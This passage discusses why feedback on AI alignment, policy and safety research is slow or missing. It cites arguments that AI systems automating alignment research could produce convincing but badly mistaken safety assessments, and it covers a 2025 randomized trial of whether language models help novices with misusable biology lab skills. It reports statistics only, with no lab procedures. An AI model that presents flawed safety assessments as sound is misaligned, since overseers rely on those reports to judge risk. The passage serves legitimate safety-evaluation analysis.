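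Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that AI systems doing research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does, so they have to study proxies such as honesty. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* contrasts this with research aimed at profit, where developers can observe fairly directly whether an AI system's ideas worked. Training that waits longer for outcomes would not solve this problem, because the feedback is missing rather than late.

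Feedback on AI policy is slow and incomplete. A law that makes companies report AI accidents might take years to show any effect, and nobody would see what would have happened without it. A model can draft the law or summarise the research behind it, and people can check that work within hours, but it would be harder to train a model to choose the better law.

Commercial demand may narrow the gap. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith agrees that companies will want AI that is good at conceptual thinking, because ordinary science requires it. He considers much alignment research similar to ordinary science, where people have a better record of judging work than in philosophy or in predicting society's future. Policy often depends on such predictions, so the comparison is less encouraging there.

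### Safety evidence that arrives late

Some evidence about the dangers of AI itself takes a long time to resolve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone could misuse. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 beginners worked on a series of tasks. About half, chosen at random, could use leading models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

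So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. It would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from using the models. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial's results came out on 18 February 2026, 180 days after it ended. Participants had started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 for the last two weeks. By the time the results came out, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon more than three times as long as GPT-5's. This makes the trial a weak guide to the risk from newer models, though it doesn't show how much more Opus 4.6 would help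 a beginner in a laboratory.

Quicker evidence was available, but it would have led a developer to overestimate how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners. Leading models had already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks. Specialists and superforecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted that 27 per cent of people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 per cent of those without. In 2026, however, a developer that relied on the trial might underestimate how much the latest models help beginners.

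Researchers could start a new trial every 90 days and get results every quarter. But if each trial took 237 days from start to publication, as this one did, the latest published trial would always have started about eight to eleven months earlier. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release seven or eight models in 237 days. The laboratory work took only 57 of the 237 days, so faster analysis and publication could remove up to three-quarters of the delay without shortening the trial.
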